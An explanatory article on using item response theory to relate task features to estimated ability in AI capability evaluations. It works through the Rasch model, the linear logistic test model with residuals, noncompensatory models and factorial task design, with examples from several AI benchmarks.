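# Linking Task Features to Estimated Ability in AI Capability Evaluation

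## How response models place tasks and AI systems on one scale

AI capability evaluation means giving an AI system (a language model, or an agent built on one) a set of tasks and scoring the results. Most evaluations report a percentage, so a system that passes 62 of 100 tasks scores 62%. That score does not show what made the other 38 tasks hard, or how the system would do on a 101st. Some evaluation designers try to recover this information by recording features of each task, such as how long a person needs to finish it or how much reasoning it takes, and using a statistical model to relate those features to an estimate of the system's ability. These statistical models come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with testing people.

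Two systems can get the same percentage of tasks right even if one passes only the easier half and the other passes some of the hardest tasks but fails some easy ones. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe two systems with the same mean score, one strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall, the other the reverse. A percentage also depends on which tasks are included, so replacing a few easy tasks with hard ones lowers scores even though the systems haven't changed. Used as a forecast, a score of 50% predicts the same chance of success on every new task, whether it is adding two small numbers or proving a theorem.

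Item response theory (IRT) is the standard psychometric answer to these problems. Testing organisations use it to build and score exams such as the GRE and the SAT. An "item" is one scored question or task. IRT gives each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both of which are numbers on the same scale. A formula called the response model converts these two numbers into the probability that the test taker succeeds at the item. For AI evaluation, analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a grid with a row for each AI system, a column for each task, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure in each cell.

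### The one-parameter model

The simplest response model carries the name of Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who published it in 1960. If system *i* has ability θ and task *j* has difficulty *b*, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, 0.88 when it is two units higher, and 0.27 when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *e*, about 2.7, on every task.

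Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, explains that a 0.70 probability of a correct answer means that 70% of test takers with the same ability would answer correctly. This interpretation suits AI systems better than the more obvious one, that a single system would answer correctly in 70% of repeated attempts. As Truong and Koyejo point out, a system often gives the same answer every time once its operators switch off random sampling.

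The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a single ability accounts for everything about a system that affects its chance of success on a task. The second, which psychometricians call local independence, is that once this ability is known, success on one task gives no further information about success on another. Real tests often violate the first assumption. Livingston gives the example of a history exam with separate questions on government, technology and the arts, though such an exam may still be close enough to one dimension for the method to work.

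### A small example

In this example, systems A, B and C have abilities −1, 0 and 2, and four tasks have difficulties −2, −1, 1 and 2. For system B on Task 3, ability minus difficulty is 0 − 1 = −1, so the predicted probability of success is 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. The other cells are calculated the same way.

| | Task 1 (−2) | Task 2 (−1) | Task 3 (1) | Task 4 (2) | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
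| System A (−1) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| System B (0) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| System C (2) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

Evaluators observe only passes and failures and must estimate ability from them. They usually use maximum likelihood, which chooses the ability that makes the observed results most probable. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) shows the procedure by hand. The evaluator starts with a guess, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual results, adjusts the guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Under the Rasch model, the final estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number.

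Now suppose system C passes Tasks 2, 3 and 4 but fails Task 1, the easiest. The chance of that failure was about 2%. With three passes out of four, C's estimated ability is 1.69. The standard error is 1.35, so the estimate is very rough, and four tasks can barely separate C from B. If C had passed all four, there would be no usable estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable, so no finite value fits best. Baker notes that estimation programs have to detect such cases and set them aside.

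The surprising part is that the estimate would also have been 1.69 if C had failed Task 4, where its chances were even. The reason is visible in the probability of a whole pattern of results, which under the Rasch model is

$$P(\text{pattern}) = \frac{e^{\theta S}\, e^{-\sum_j y_j b_j}}{\prod_j \left(1 + e^{\theta - b_j}\right)}$$

Here *S* is the number of passes and *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Ability appears only alongside the total *S* and in a denominator that is the same for all patterns, so the ability estimate does not depend on which tasks the system failed. Statisticians call the total a sufficient statistic for ability. However, at any ability, failing only Task 1 is about 55 times less probable than failing only Task 4. An analyst who checks how well the model fits would notice such an unlikely failure, but the ability score alone would not reveal it.

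If the Rasch model holds and every system attempts the same tasks, ranking systems by percentage gives the same order as ranking them by estimated ability, which somewhat weakens the complaint about percentages. The model helps when systems attempt different tasks. If the task difficulties are known, a system that took only easy tasks and one that took only hard tasks can be placed on the same scale, and the formula predicts how each would do on the tasks that only the other attempted.

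### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model treats a failure on one task as worth the same as a failure on any other, which is often implausible. Some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones sharply, and others hardly at all. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

A large *a* makes the curve steep, so the chance of success climbs from low to high over a short stretch of the ability scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a running comparison of AI systems by the research group Epoch AI, applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A system must gain about 35 index points to raise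 its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at distinguishing systems near its own difficulty, but gives little information about systems far above or below it.

When discriminations are unequal, a system's ability estimate depends on which tasks it fails. If Task 1 has a discrimination of 2 and the others stay at 1, system C's estimate is 1.64 when it fails only Task 4 but −0.15 when it fails only Task 1. The lower estimate is slightly below system B's ability, even though C passed two hard tasks, because C failed an easy task with high discrimination. Livingston warns that when a test taker passes hard items and misses easy ones, no ability value makes the results very probable, and the best-fitting value may be far from the true ability. The warning seems especially relevant to AI systems, because a badly formatted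 answer or a broken test environment puts the same 0 in the grid as a real lack of ability.

Psychometricians disagree about what to do when tasks differ in discrimination. Truong and Koyejo describe a Rasch school, whose members would discard tasks that do not fit the simple model because they believe such tasks do not measure the same thing as the rest. Others would keep the tasks and use the more complex formula. In AI evaluation, the discarded tasks may be the interesting ones, but using the more complex formula gives up the simple link between total score and ability.

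The three-parameter model deals with multiple-choice questions, where even a very weak system will sometimes pick the right option:

$$P(\text{success}) = c_j + \frac{1 - c_j}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The guessing parameter *c* sets a floor under the curve, near 0.25 for a question with four options. This floor slightly changes the meaning of difficulty, because a system whose ability equals the task's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of success instead of 50%. Guessing also makes a pass weaker evidence of ability. For a task with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, Baker calculates that the information from a response by a test taker of ability 0 is 0.34 without guessing and 0.14 with a floor of 0.2, where information is one over the squared standard error. The two-parameter model is usually enough for tasks such as writing a working program, where a lucky guess is almost impossible.

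### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

Add 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the example above. All the differences stay the same, so all the probabilities do too, and no amount of data could show which set of numbers is right. The two-parameter model is looser still: multiply every ability and difficulty by 10, divide every discrimination by 10, and again nothing observable changes. Somebody has to choose the zero and the unit. (In the Rasch model, holding discrimination at 1 settles the unit, so only the zero remains.)

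Comparing ability estimates from separately analysed tests can mislead, because each analysis has its own zero point. Baker describes three ten-item tests of the same trait, one easy, one hard and one in between, taken by the same 16 people. The software analysed each test separately and set its average difficulty to zero. One person's estimated ability was −0.42 on the middle test and 1.02 on the easy one, though their actual ability had not changed. The estimates differed because zero on the easy test marked a lower level of ability. To put separate tests on one scale, an analyst needs a link between them, such as people who took both or items that appear in both.

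Epoch AI fixes its scale in two steps. While fitting the model, it requires the benchmark difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary and compares it to Elo ratings in chess, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than 130. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because together with a benchmark's slope they translate into a change in expected score.

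### Early use on AI systems

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, described their work as the first use of IRT in natural language processing. They took 180 pairs of sentences from a standard dataset. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the 124 pairs that passed their checks. They then scored a neural network on the scale defined by the workers' answers. On the easier implication pairs, its accuracy was 96.5%, but its estimated ability was −0.13, slightly below the average worker, because people found those pairs easy too. On the harder contradiction pairs, its accuracy was 78.9% and its estimated ability was 1.78, above about 96% of the workers.

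More recent work mostly calibrates tasks on the answers of AI systems, so zero no longer represents an average person. Some of it also changes the data in the grid. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the probability that a system gives to the correct option, where available, instead of a 1 or 0. The same paper cautions that task parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of systems are much less precise than those estimated from large human samples.

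### Tasks as names

All the models so far represent a task only as a column in the grid of results. They estimate its difficulty from which systems passed and which failed, without using the task's wording. Shuffling the task texts while leaving the results in place would therefore change none of the estimates. More data of the same kind would not remove this limitation.

The conference tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists two consequences. A new task has no difficulty value until some systems have attempted it, so the response model cannot predict performance on it. A system's estimated ability also depends on which other systems are in the sample, which is awkward when the sample is whatever the evaluators chose to run.

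The tutorial's example is addition. Most people can see that 31 + 26 is easier than 39 + 96, and that 316184915 + 269435716 is much harder than 111111111 + 333333333, even though all four numbers in the second pair of sums have nine digits. They can also explain that difficulty depends on the number of digits, the carrying and the variety of digits. An ordinary response model could rank these four sums by difficulty after enough systems had tried them, but it would not show why some are harder or predict the difficulty of a new sum. Both require a model in which difficulty depends on recorded features of the task.

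## Writing task difficulty as a function of task features

In 1973 Gerhard Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, published a response model of this kind. He wanted teachers to be able to split a school subject into small units and know how hard each unit was. His linear logistic test model (LLTM) keeps the Rasch formula for the probability of success, but replaces each task's separate difficulty with a weighted sum of the task's features:

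$$b_j = w_0 + w_1 x_{j1} + w_2 x_{j2} + \dots + w_K x_{jK}$$

Here *x*ⱼₖ is the value of feature *k* for task *j*. Experts record these values without looking at the results. The weight *w* for a feature is the difficulty that one unit of that feature adds, and the analyst estimates the weights from the results.

For the four sums from Lalor and colleagues, the matrix has a column of ones for the constant, then one column each for digits, carries and different digits:

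$$
\begin{pmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \\ b_3 \\ b_4 \end{pmatrix} =
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 9 & 5 & 9 \\ 1 & 9 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} w_0 \\ w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The table of feature values, which psychometricians call a Q-matrix, has one row each for 31 + 26, 39 + 96, 316184915 + 269435716 and 111111111 + 333333333. The sum 39 + 96 has two-digit numbers, two carries and three different digits, so its difficulty is the constant plus 2 times the weight for number length, 2 times the weight for carries and 3 times the weight for different digits.

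Four sums would not test the model, because its four adjustable numbers can reproduce any four difficulties here. With 40 sums, the same four numbers may fail to reproduce all 40 difficulties. If they succeed, the model can also be used to estimate the difficulty of a 41st sum that no system has attempted.

Fischer tried the model on 29 calculus problems, using eight rules of differentiation as the features. *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) reports that the difficulties calculated from the rules' weights correlated at 0.87 with the ordinary Rasch difficulties. Two rules, the product rule and the rule for exponentials, had no detectable effect on difficulty.

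### When the weights have unique values

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth feature to the addition example, the number of places without a carry. Every place in a sum either produces a carry or doesn't, so the two counts always add up to the number of digits. The analyst could raise the weight for digits by 1, lower the weights for both kinds of place by 1, and get the same difficulty for every sum. The analyst therefore can't tell from any amount of data which set of weights is correct. The matrix lacks full column rank because one of its columns is a linear combination of the others.

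This overlap does not harm forecasts, because it holds for every possible sum. An accidental overlap in one task set is worse. If every specialist task in a set takes four steps and every other task takes two, the results cannot show whether the specialist tasks are hard because of the knowledge they require or the number of steps. The model then cannot give a definite forecast for a two-step specialist task.

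An analyst who checks only the feature columns can miss such an overlap. The values for steps and specialist knowledge are (4, 1) for one kind of task and (2, 0) for the other, and neither column is a multiple of the other. But the ability scale has no natural zero, so only differences between difficulties affect the results. *Equivalent Linear Logistic Test Models* (Bechger, Verstralen and Verhelst, 2000) therefore adjusts the matrix before checking it, for instance by subtracting one task's row from all the rows. Here that leaves (2, 1) and (0, 0), so the steps column is exactly twice the knowledge column. The paper proves that the weights have unique values if and only if the adjusted matrix has full column rank. When different systems attempt different tasks, whether the weights are unique also depends on which systems attempted which tasks. *The equivalence of LLTMs depends on the design*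 (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows this with an invented example.

Even a matrix that passes this check may not determine which theory of difficulty is right. One researcher might hold that each digit adds 0.2 to difficulty and each carry adds a further 0.3, while another might hold that there are two kinds of place, those without a carry, which add 0.2, and those with one, which add 0.5. Both theories give the same difficulty for every sum.

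Models that are only approximately equivalent are also hard to tell apart. Bechger and colleagues reanalysed 300 people's answers to five questions. An earlier researcher had counted how often each question required each of two mental operations. A model that predicted difficulty from these counts fitted slightly worse than the Rasch model. Changing one count for the fourth question removed most of the gap, and so did changing one count for the fifth. They conclude that choosing between the two changes requires an argument about the subject matter.

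### Why the original model usually fails its test

Analysts test the LLTM by comparing it with the Rasch model, which gives each task its own difficulty and so always fits at least as well. They compare twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of tasks, minus the number of feature weights, minus one. Alexandrowicz (2009) observes in *A Note on the Sampling Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test* that this test rejects the LLTM in most applications.

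In a standard teaching dataset, a statistical test rejects the feature-based model even though the features predict difficulty well. Researchers described four frustrating situations to 316 psychology students, such as a bus failing to stop, and asked whether they would curse, scold or shout, or would want to. The 24 questions differ in three features: wanting or doing, who is to blame, and the kind of outburst. "Difficulty" here means how reluctant people are to say yes. Wilson and De Boeck fitted both the feature-based model and the Rasch model in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, a chapter of their 2004 book. For wanting to scold when the bus fails to stop, the feature weights add up to a difficulty of −0.70, against −0.57 in the Rasch model. Over all 24 questions, the two models' difficulties correlate at 0.94. Yet the test of the feature-based model against the Rasch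 model gave a statistic of 159.6 on 19 degrees of freedom, where a correct model would give about 19.

The LLTM equation has no error term, so five numbers have to produce all 24 difficulties exactly. An error of 0.13 on one question is trivial for most purposes, but it still violates the model. The test statistic grows with the number of respondents while the errors stay the same size, so a large enough sample will reveal any error, however small. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* calls the result "almost always significant". We can therefore infer little from a failed test about how much of the difficulty the features explain.

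Sometimes the test rejects the LLTM too often even when the model is true. Alexandrowicz simulated data for which the LLTM was exactly true, using 37 feature matrices. The false rejection rate stayed near the intended 5% for most matrices, but it was about 10% for one with many nearly identical columns. He recommends simulating the test for the particular matrix in use.

A test can also fail because nobody recorded a relevant feature. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a university statistics exam for which Kubinger had listed the operations each question required, such as checking whether data were paired. These operations did not account for the questions' difficulties. The LLTM fitted as well as the Rasch model only after Kubinger added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, which are unrelated to statistics.

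### Adding a residual

The usual repair is the one that ordinary regression has always had, an error term:

$$b_j = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_{jk} + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The residual difficulty ε is the part of a task's difficulty that its recorded features do not account for, and σ is the standard deviation of ε across tasks. Including ε allows two tasks with the same features to differ in difficulty. In effect, each combination of feature values describes a population of possible tasks, and the evaluator has drawn one or a few of them.

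In *Random Item IRT Models*, De Boeck (2008) fitted both versions to the verbal aggression data. One extra parameter reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 8,238 to 8,150. The residual variance was 0.16, compared with a variance in difficulty of 1.28 without any features, so the features explained 87.5% of the variance.

The feature weights hardly changed, but their standard errors more than doubled. The effect of doing rather than wanting went from 0.68 (standard error 0.06) to 0.71 (standard error 0.15). In the original LLTM, every response counts as new evidence about a weight, but once tasks have residuals, the number of tasks limits the precision. If half of *J* tasks have some yes-or-no feature, the standard error of its weight is at least about 2σ/√*J*, however many people or systems attempt them. With 24 tasks and a σ of 0.4, this comes to 0.16, close to what De Boeck found.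 Halving the standard error would take about four times as many tasks, and adding respondents would barely reduce it.

De Boeck warns that an effect that looks significant in the original LLTM may no longer be significant when a residual is added. The effects in his data were large enough to remain significant. He considers the original model almost always misspecified, so the larger standard errors from the model with the residual seem more trustworthy.

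### A forecast for one task

Suppose an analyst has estimated the following rule for a set of research tasks:

$$\text{difficulty} = -1 + 0.5 \times \text{steps} + 1 \text{ if the task needs specialist knowledge}$$

A four-step specialist task has a predicted difficulty of −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. A system with an ability of 1.2 falls 0.8 short, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^0.8), or about 0.31.

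That figure applies to a task whose difficulty is exactly 2. Suppose instead that the residual difficulty has a standard deviation of 1. A four-step specialist task that happens to be one unit harder than predicted gives the system a 14% chance, and one that is a unit easier gives it 55%. The easier task adds 24 percentage points and the harder one takes away only 17, so the average goes up. Over the whole distribution of residuals the average chance is about 0.34. A common shortcut divides the gap between ability and difficulty by √(1 + σ²/2.89) before applying the Rasch formula, and gives 0.33. (The 2.89 is the variance of the normal curve that best imitates the logistic one.)

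On easy tasks, averaging lowers the forecast instead of raising it. A one-step task without specialist knowledge has a difficulty of −0.5, and the system's chance of success falls from 0.85 to 0.81 after averaging. Unexplained difficulty always moves a forecast towards one half. If its standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the forecast for the specialist task would be 0.38.

To estimate the expected pass rate on a new batch of four-step specialist tasks, an evaluator should use the figure averaged over the residual. Leaving out the residual would make the forecast too close to 0% or 100%, and this error grows as the features explain less of the variation in difficulty.

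### Features of systems, and features that interact with ability

Nothing restricts this approach to tasks. Ability can also be a weighted sum of recorded features plus a residual:

$$\theta_i = v_1 z_{i1} + v_2 z_{i2} + \dots + e_i$$

The features *z* might be age or schooling for people, and the amount of computing used in training or the release date for AI systems. Wilson and De Boeck classify response models by whether they use features of persons, tasks, both or neither. They call a model "descriptive" for persons or tasks if it only gives each one a number, and "explanatory" if it relates that number to features.

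| | No features of respondents | Features of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No features of tasks | Doubly descriptive (the Rasch model) | Person explanatory (latent regression) |
| Features of tasks | Item explanatory (the LLTM) | Doubly explanatory (both combined) |

The last three are all called explanatory response models. Task features allow forecasts for new tasks, and system features allow them for new systems. A doubly explanatory model could forecast how an untested system would do on an unattempted task, though both residuals would add to the uncertainty. Wilson and De Boeck's own doubly explanatory model has an error term for respondents but not for tasks, an asymmetry they say is not required.

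*Explanatory Response Models* (De Boeck and Wilson, 2018) adds features that describe a specific pairing of respondent and task. An AI example would be whether the task had appeared in the system's training data, which may differ between systems.

A task feature can also interact with ability, so that it matters more for strong systems than for weak ones. In the Rasch model the logarithm of the odds of success is simply θ − *b*. An interaction adds a term in which ability multiplies the feature:

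$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j + \gamma\,\theta_i\,x_j$$

Suppose *x* is the number of steps, each step adds 0.5 to difficulty as before, and γ is −0.1. Each extra step then sets back a system of ability 0 by 0.5 units and a system of ability 2 by 0.7 units. The stronger system's advantage shrinks from 2 units on a task with no steps to 1.2 on a task with four, which means that tasks with more steps have lower discrimination.

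Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, report an interaction in this direction on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering 57 subjects. As the questions required deeper reasoning, the probability of a correct answer fell more steeply for more capable systems than for weaker ones. Guessing could produce the same pattern, since a weak system's accuracy has little room to fall if it is already near the guessing rate. The effect remained when Paquin and Jain added a guessing floor to the response model.

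Interactions have a price. Wilson and De Boeck note that the Rasch tradition excludes them because a person's measured ability would then depend on which items the test includes. Comparing two systems would likewise require saying on what kind of task. (A weight can also differ between groups of tasks or systems, which is a separate complication.)

### When every step has to succeed

All the models so far are additive, so a system that is weak at one part of a task can make up for it by being strong at another, or by having a high enough overall ability. This is implausible for tasks where a single failed step ruins the result. For example, an agent that analyzes the wrong dataset fails the task however good its analysis is.

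Susan Embretson, an American psychologist, published a response model for such tasks in 1980, under the name Whitely. Each component of the task has its own difficulty, and each test taker has a separate ability for each component. The chance of success on the whole task is the product of the chances on the components:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})}}$$

Each factor is the probability of completing one component correctly, given success on the preceding one. In 1984 Embretson combined this model with Fischer's, so that the difficulty of each component is a weighted sum of features.

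Suppose a task requires finding a document and then reasoning about it. A system's ability exceeds the difficulty of the search by 3 but falls short of the difficulty of the reasoning by 2. An additive model sums the two differences to get 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. The product rule multiplies the chances of success on the two steps, 0.95 × 0.12, which gives about 11%. If the system became much better at searching, with a surplus of 6, the additive forecast would rise to 98%, while the product would rise only to about 12%. Psychometricians call additive models compensatory and product models noncompensatory.

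The two rules also treat additional steps differently. In the product model, four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 66% chance overall, and sixteen give 19%. An extra step multiplies the *probability* of success by a constant in the product model, but multiplies the *odds* in the additive model. When success is already rare, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the two rules make similar forecasts. The forecasts diverge when success is likely. For a system with a 99% chance of success, a further step that succeeds 61% of the time lowers the chance to 60% under the product rule. The additive rule with a weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by the same 0.61, which lowers the chance only to 98.4%. Long tasks on which strong systems usually succeed would therefore be useful for testing which rule fits better.

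Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In their example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of the same abilities. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. An additive rule with equal weights would predict success, because the surpluses on the other three abilities add up to six levels.

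The product rule needs more detailed data than the additive one. A failed task doesn't show which component failed, so Embretson's 1980 model relied on separate subtasks that tested each component. An agent evaluation that scores intermediate milestones could provide similar data. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* presents a later version for broad tests in which different items involve different components. The rule also doesn't account for recovery. An agent that notices a mistake and tries again has a better chance of success than the product of its first-attempt chances, so the formula probably suits some agent tasks better than others.

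### Fitting in two stages or all at once

An analyst can estimate an explanatory model in two ways. In the two-stage method, the analyst first fits an ordinary response model to the grid of results to get a difficulty for every task, then regresses those difficulties on the task features. In the joint method, the analyst puts the regression equation inside the response model and estimates the abilities, the feature weights and the size of the residual together.

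Paquin and Jain used the two-stage approach, first estimating the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 language models, then regressing difficulty on nine measures of the question's text, such as the density of names and the depth of the reasoning. These measures explained only 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. The difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the residuals have one of about 2.2, so these features alone barely reduce the uncertainty in a forecast of difficulty.

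Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted all parts of their model jointly. Their data cover 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long each task takes a skilled person. They model a task's difficulty as a smooth curve of the logarithm of human time, plus an effect shared by tasks in the same family, plus a residual for each task. To fit the model by maximum likelihood, they average over the possible values of the family effects and residuals, using an iterative algorithm and numerical integration. They also let the spread of the residuals vary with human time, since features may describe short tasks better than long ones, or the reverse.

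The regression in the two-stage method treats each estimated difficulty as exact and ignores its standard error. In the Rasch model, if *N* systems attempt a task once each, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√*N*, even if the analyst knows every ability exactly. With 1,000 systems this minimum is 0.06, which hardly matters. With 26 systems it is 0.39, which gives a variance of 0.15, about as large as the residual variance in De Boeck's data. In a regression on such estimates, the residual variance would come out as 0.31 instead of the true 0.16, because it would include the estimation error. Features that explain 87.5% of the variation in difficulty would then seem to explain 78%.

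Difficulty estimates are most precise for tasks that about half the systems pass and least precise for tasks that nearly all of them pass or fail, but an unweighted regression counts every task equally. A task that no system passes has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, just as a system that passes every task has no finite ability estimate. An analyst who estimates difficulties first and then regresses them on features must either drop these tasks, which are usually the hardest, or use a prior to assign them a value. A joint fit predicts their difficulty from their features, and the residual distribution keeps the estimate finite.

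Paquin and Jain argue that the error in their difficulty estimates is negligible. They estimated the difficulties separately from two random halves of the 1,000 language models, and the two sets correlated at 0.992. This is good evidence that ordinary sampling noise is small. It is weaker evidence that the difficulties would be similar in a different population of models, because the 1,000 comprise only 50 combinations of base family and size, and each half must contain close relatives of models in the other. A study with only a few dozen models could not use this argument. To recover part of what the two-stage method loses, an analyst can give more weight to precisely estimated difficulties and subtract the known error variance from the residual variance.

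Joint fitting without a residual can mislead more than two-stage fitting. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a study by Chen, MacDonald and Leu in which 2,612 Taiwanese students worked on fractions problems. All six proposed operations affected difficulty in the LLTM, but two had no significant effect in a regression on the Rasch difficulties. The researchers blamed the regression because it was based on few problems. De Boeck's results suggest that the fault lay instead with the original LLTM, which has no residual and so treated the large number of students as if it made up for the small number of problems.

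With the residual included, the joint model estimates and explains difficulty in one step (Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers, 2026, *When measurement meets machine learning*). In the Rasch case, it is also a generalized linear mixed model, a standard kind of regression for grouped data, and *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains how such models relate to response models. General statistical software can therefore fit the joint model. De Boeck got almost the same weights from two programs that use different methods.

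Two-stage fitting still has an advantage when the analyst doubts the features. The first stage estimates difficulties without assuming what makes tasks hard, so analysts can try different sets of features, or any machine-learning method, on the same estimates. In a joint fit, the features help determine the difficulties of tasks with few attempts, which in turn affect the estimated abilities of the systems that attempted them. Good features make all these estimates more precise, but a badly chosen one can bias them. To find out which method better forecasts the difficulty of new tasks, evaluators have to test both on tasks held out from the fitting.

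## Designing task sets that separate the effects of features

Most benchmarks are collections of tasks that somebody wrote for another purpose or picked because they looked hard. Their features are usually correlated. Long programming tasks tend to involve large codebases, and large codebases tend to be unfamiliar, so the results may show that long tasks are harder without showing why.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of 600 tasks about conflicts between agents that operate computers, lists the properties that might explain its tasks' difficulty, but most were useless for this purpose. The field named "difficulty" was 3 for every task, and the fields for domain, template and weight never varied either. The permitted tools varied only with the scenario, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated. The best candidate was the number of separately scored parts, which ranged from 2 to 14.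 Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 29.7% of the tasks with two to four parts and 6.7% of those with seven or more. Its average score fell only from 0.585 to 0.538, which suggests that the pass rate fell because there were more parts to get right, and that each part was not much harder.

### When two features always occur together

Suppose a short programming task in familiar code has a difficulty of 0, a long task is 1 unit harder, and an unfamiliar codebase adds 2 units. If every long task in a collection involves unfamiliar code and every short task involves familiar code, the results show two groups of tasks, one at difficulty 0 and one at 3. As with the earlier overlap between steps and specialist knowledge, no amount of such data can show how much of the 3-unit difference comes from each feature. Statisticians call such features confounded.

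Forecasts for more tasks of the same two kinds would still be accurate, but forecasts for a long task in familiar code could be wrong. The true difficulty of such a task is 1, so a system with an ability of 1.5 has a 62% chance of success on it. An analyst who had recorded only length would predict a difficulty of 3 and a chance of 18%, while one who had recorded only familiarity would predict a difficulty of 0 and a chance of 82%. Some regression methods would split the 3 units equally between the two features and predict 50%, which is closer only by coincidence.

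The remedy is to include all four combinations:

| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | 0 | 2 |
| Long task | 1 | 3 |

Length now adds 1 in both columns and unfamiliarity adds 2 in both rows, so the analyst can recover both weights. This is a crossed, or factorial, design. If the bottom right cell had been 4 instead of 3, the analyst would also have found an interaction, with length adding 1 in familiar code and 2 in unfamiliar code.

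Crossing the features also requires fewer tasks. With 80 tasks, 20 in each cell, the analyst can compare 40 long tasks with 40 short ones, then use the same 80 to compare 40 familiar tasks with 40 unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who changed one feature at a time, using only short familiar, long familiar and short unfamiliar tasks, would need 120 tasks for the same precision and could not detect an interaction between length and familiarity.

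Real collections are rarely confounded this completely. Suppose 36 of the 40 long tasks involve unfamiliar code, and 36 of the 40 short tasks involve familiar code. The analyst can estimate both weights, but no more precisely than with a balanced set of 29 tasks. Separating the two effects depends almost entirely on the eight exceptions, so one or two unusual tasks among them could change the estimates.

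### A crossed set of logic puzzles

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, generated puzzles for every combination of three settings. Each puzzle describes several people by attributes such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A sequence of statements then changes these attributes, for instance by making everyone in green socks listen to electronic music, and the system has to report one attribute of one person at the end. The first setting, which the researchers call intrinsic difficulty, has five levels from 1 to 10 and controls the number of people, attributes and conditions. The second is the number of statements, with four levels from 20 to 250. The third is the share of statements that affect the person asked about, with seven levels from 5% to 95%. Thirteen open-weight systems attempted 100 puzzles for each of the 140 combinations, and nine others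 attempted 10 for each.

The number of statements mattered most. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 89% of the puzzles with 20 statements and 27% of those with 250. At 250 statements, only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) solved more than half. Each number of statements occurred equally often with every level of the other two settings, so differences in the number of people or distracting statements can't explain these drops.

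Kaiser and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each system, with the three settings as features. For GPT-5, each step of intrinsic difficulty lowered the log-odds of success by 0.39, and each tenfold increase in the number of statements lowered them by 5.11. With the other settings at their averages, the regression predicts a 50% chance of success for GPT-5 on a puzzle of 383 statements. This is an extrapolation, because the longest puzzle GPT-5 attempted was much shorter.

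Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest decline with length, with a weight of −9.15. But at 250 statements, 268 of its 350 attempts failed because they reached the researchers' limit of about 32,000 tokens for input and output combined. Length caused these failures in the sense that shorter puzzles would have avoided them, but the failures don't show that the system couldn't keep track of 250 statements. With a larger token budget, its weight for length might have been much smaller.

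### Choosing features and levels

An evaluator can start from the claim they want to make about a system and work back to the tasks. Evidence-centred design, which the psychometrician Robert Mislevy and others developed for educational tests, takes this approach. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2004) presents an assessment as an argument from evidence. The designer first specifies which abilities the test should measure (the "student model"), then what in a person's work would count as evidence of those abilities and how to turn that evidence into an ability estimate (the "evidence model"), and only then what kind of task would produce such work (the "task model").

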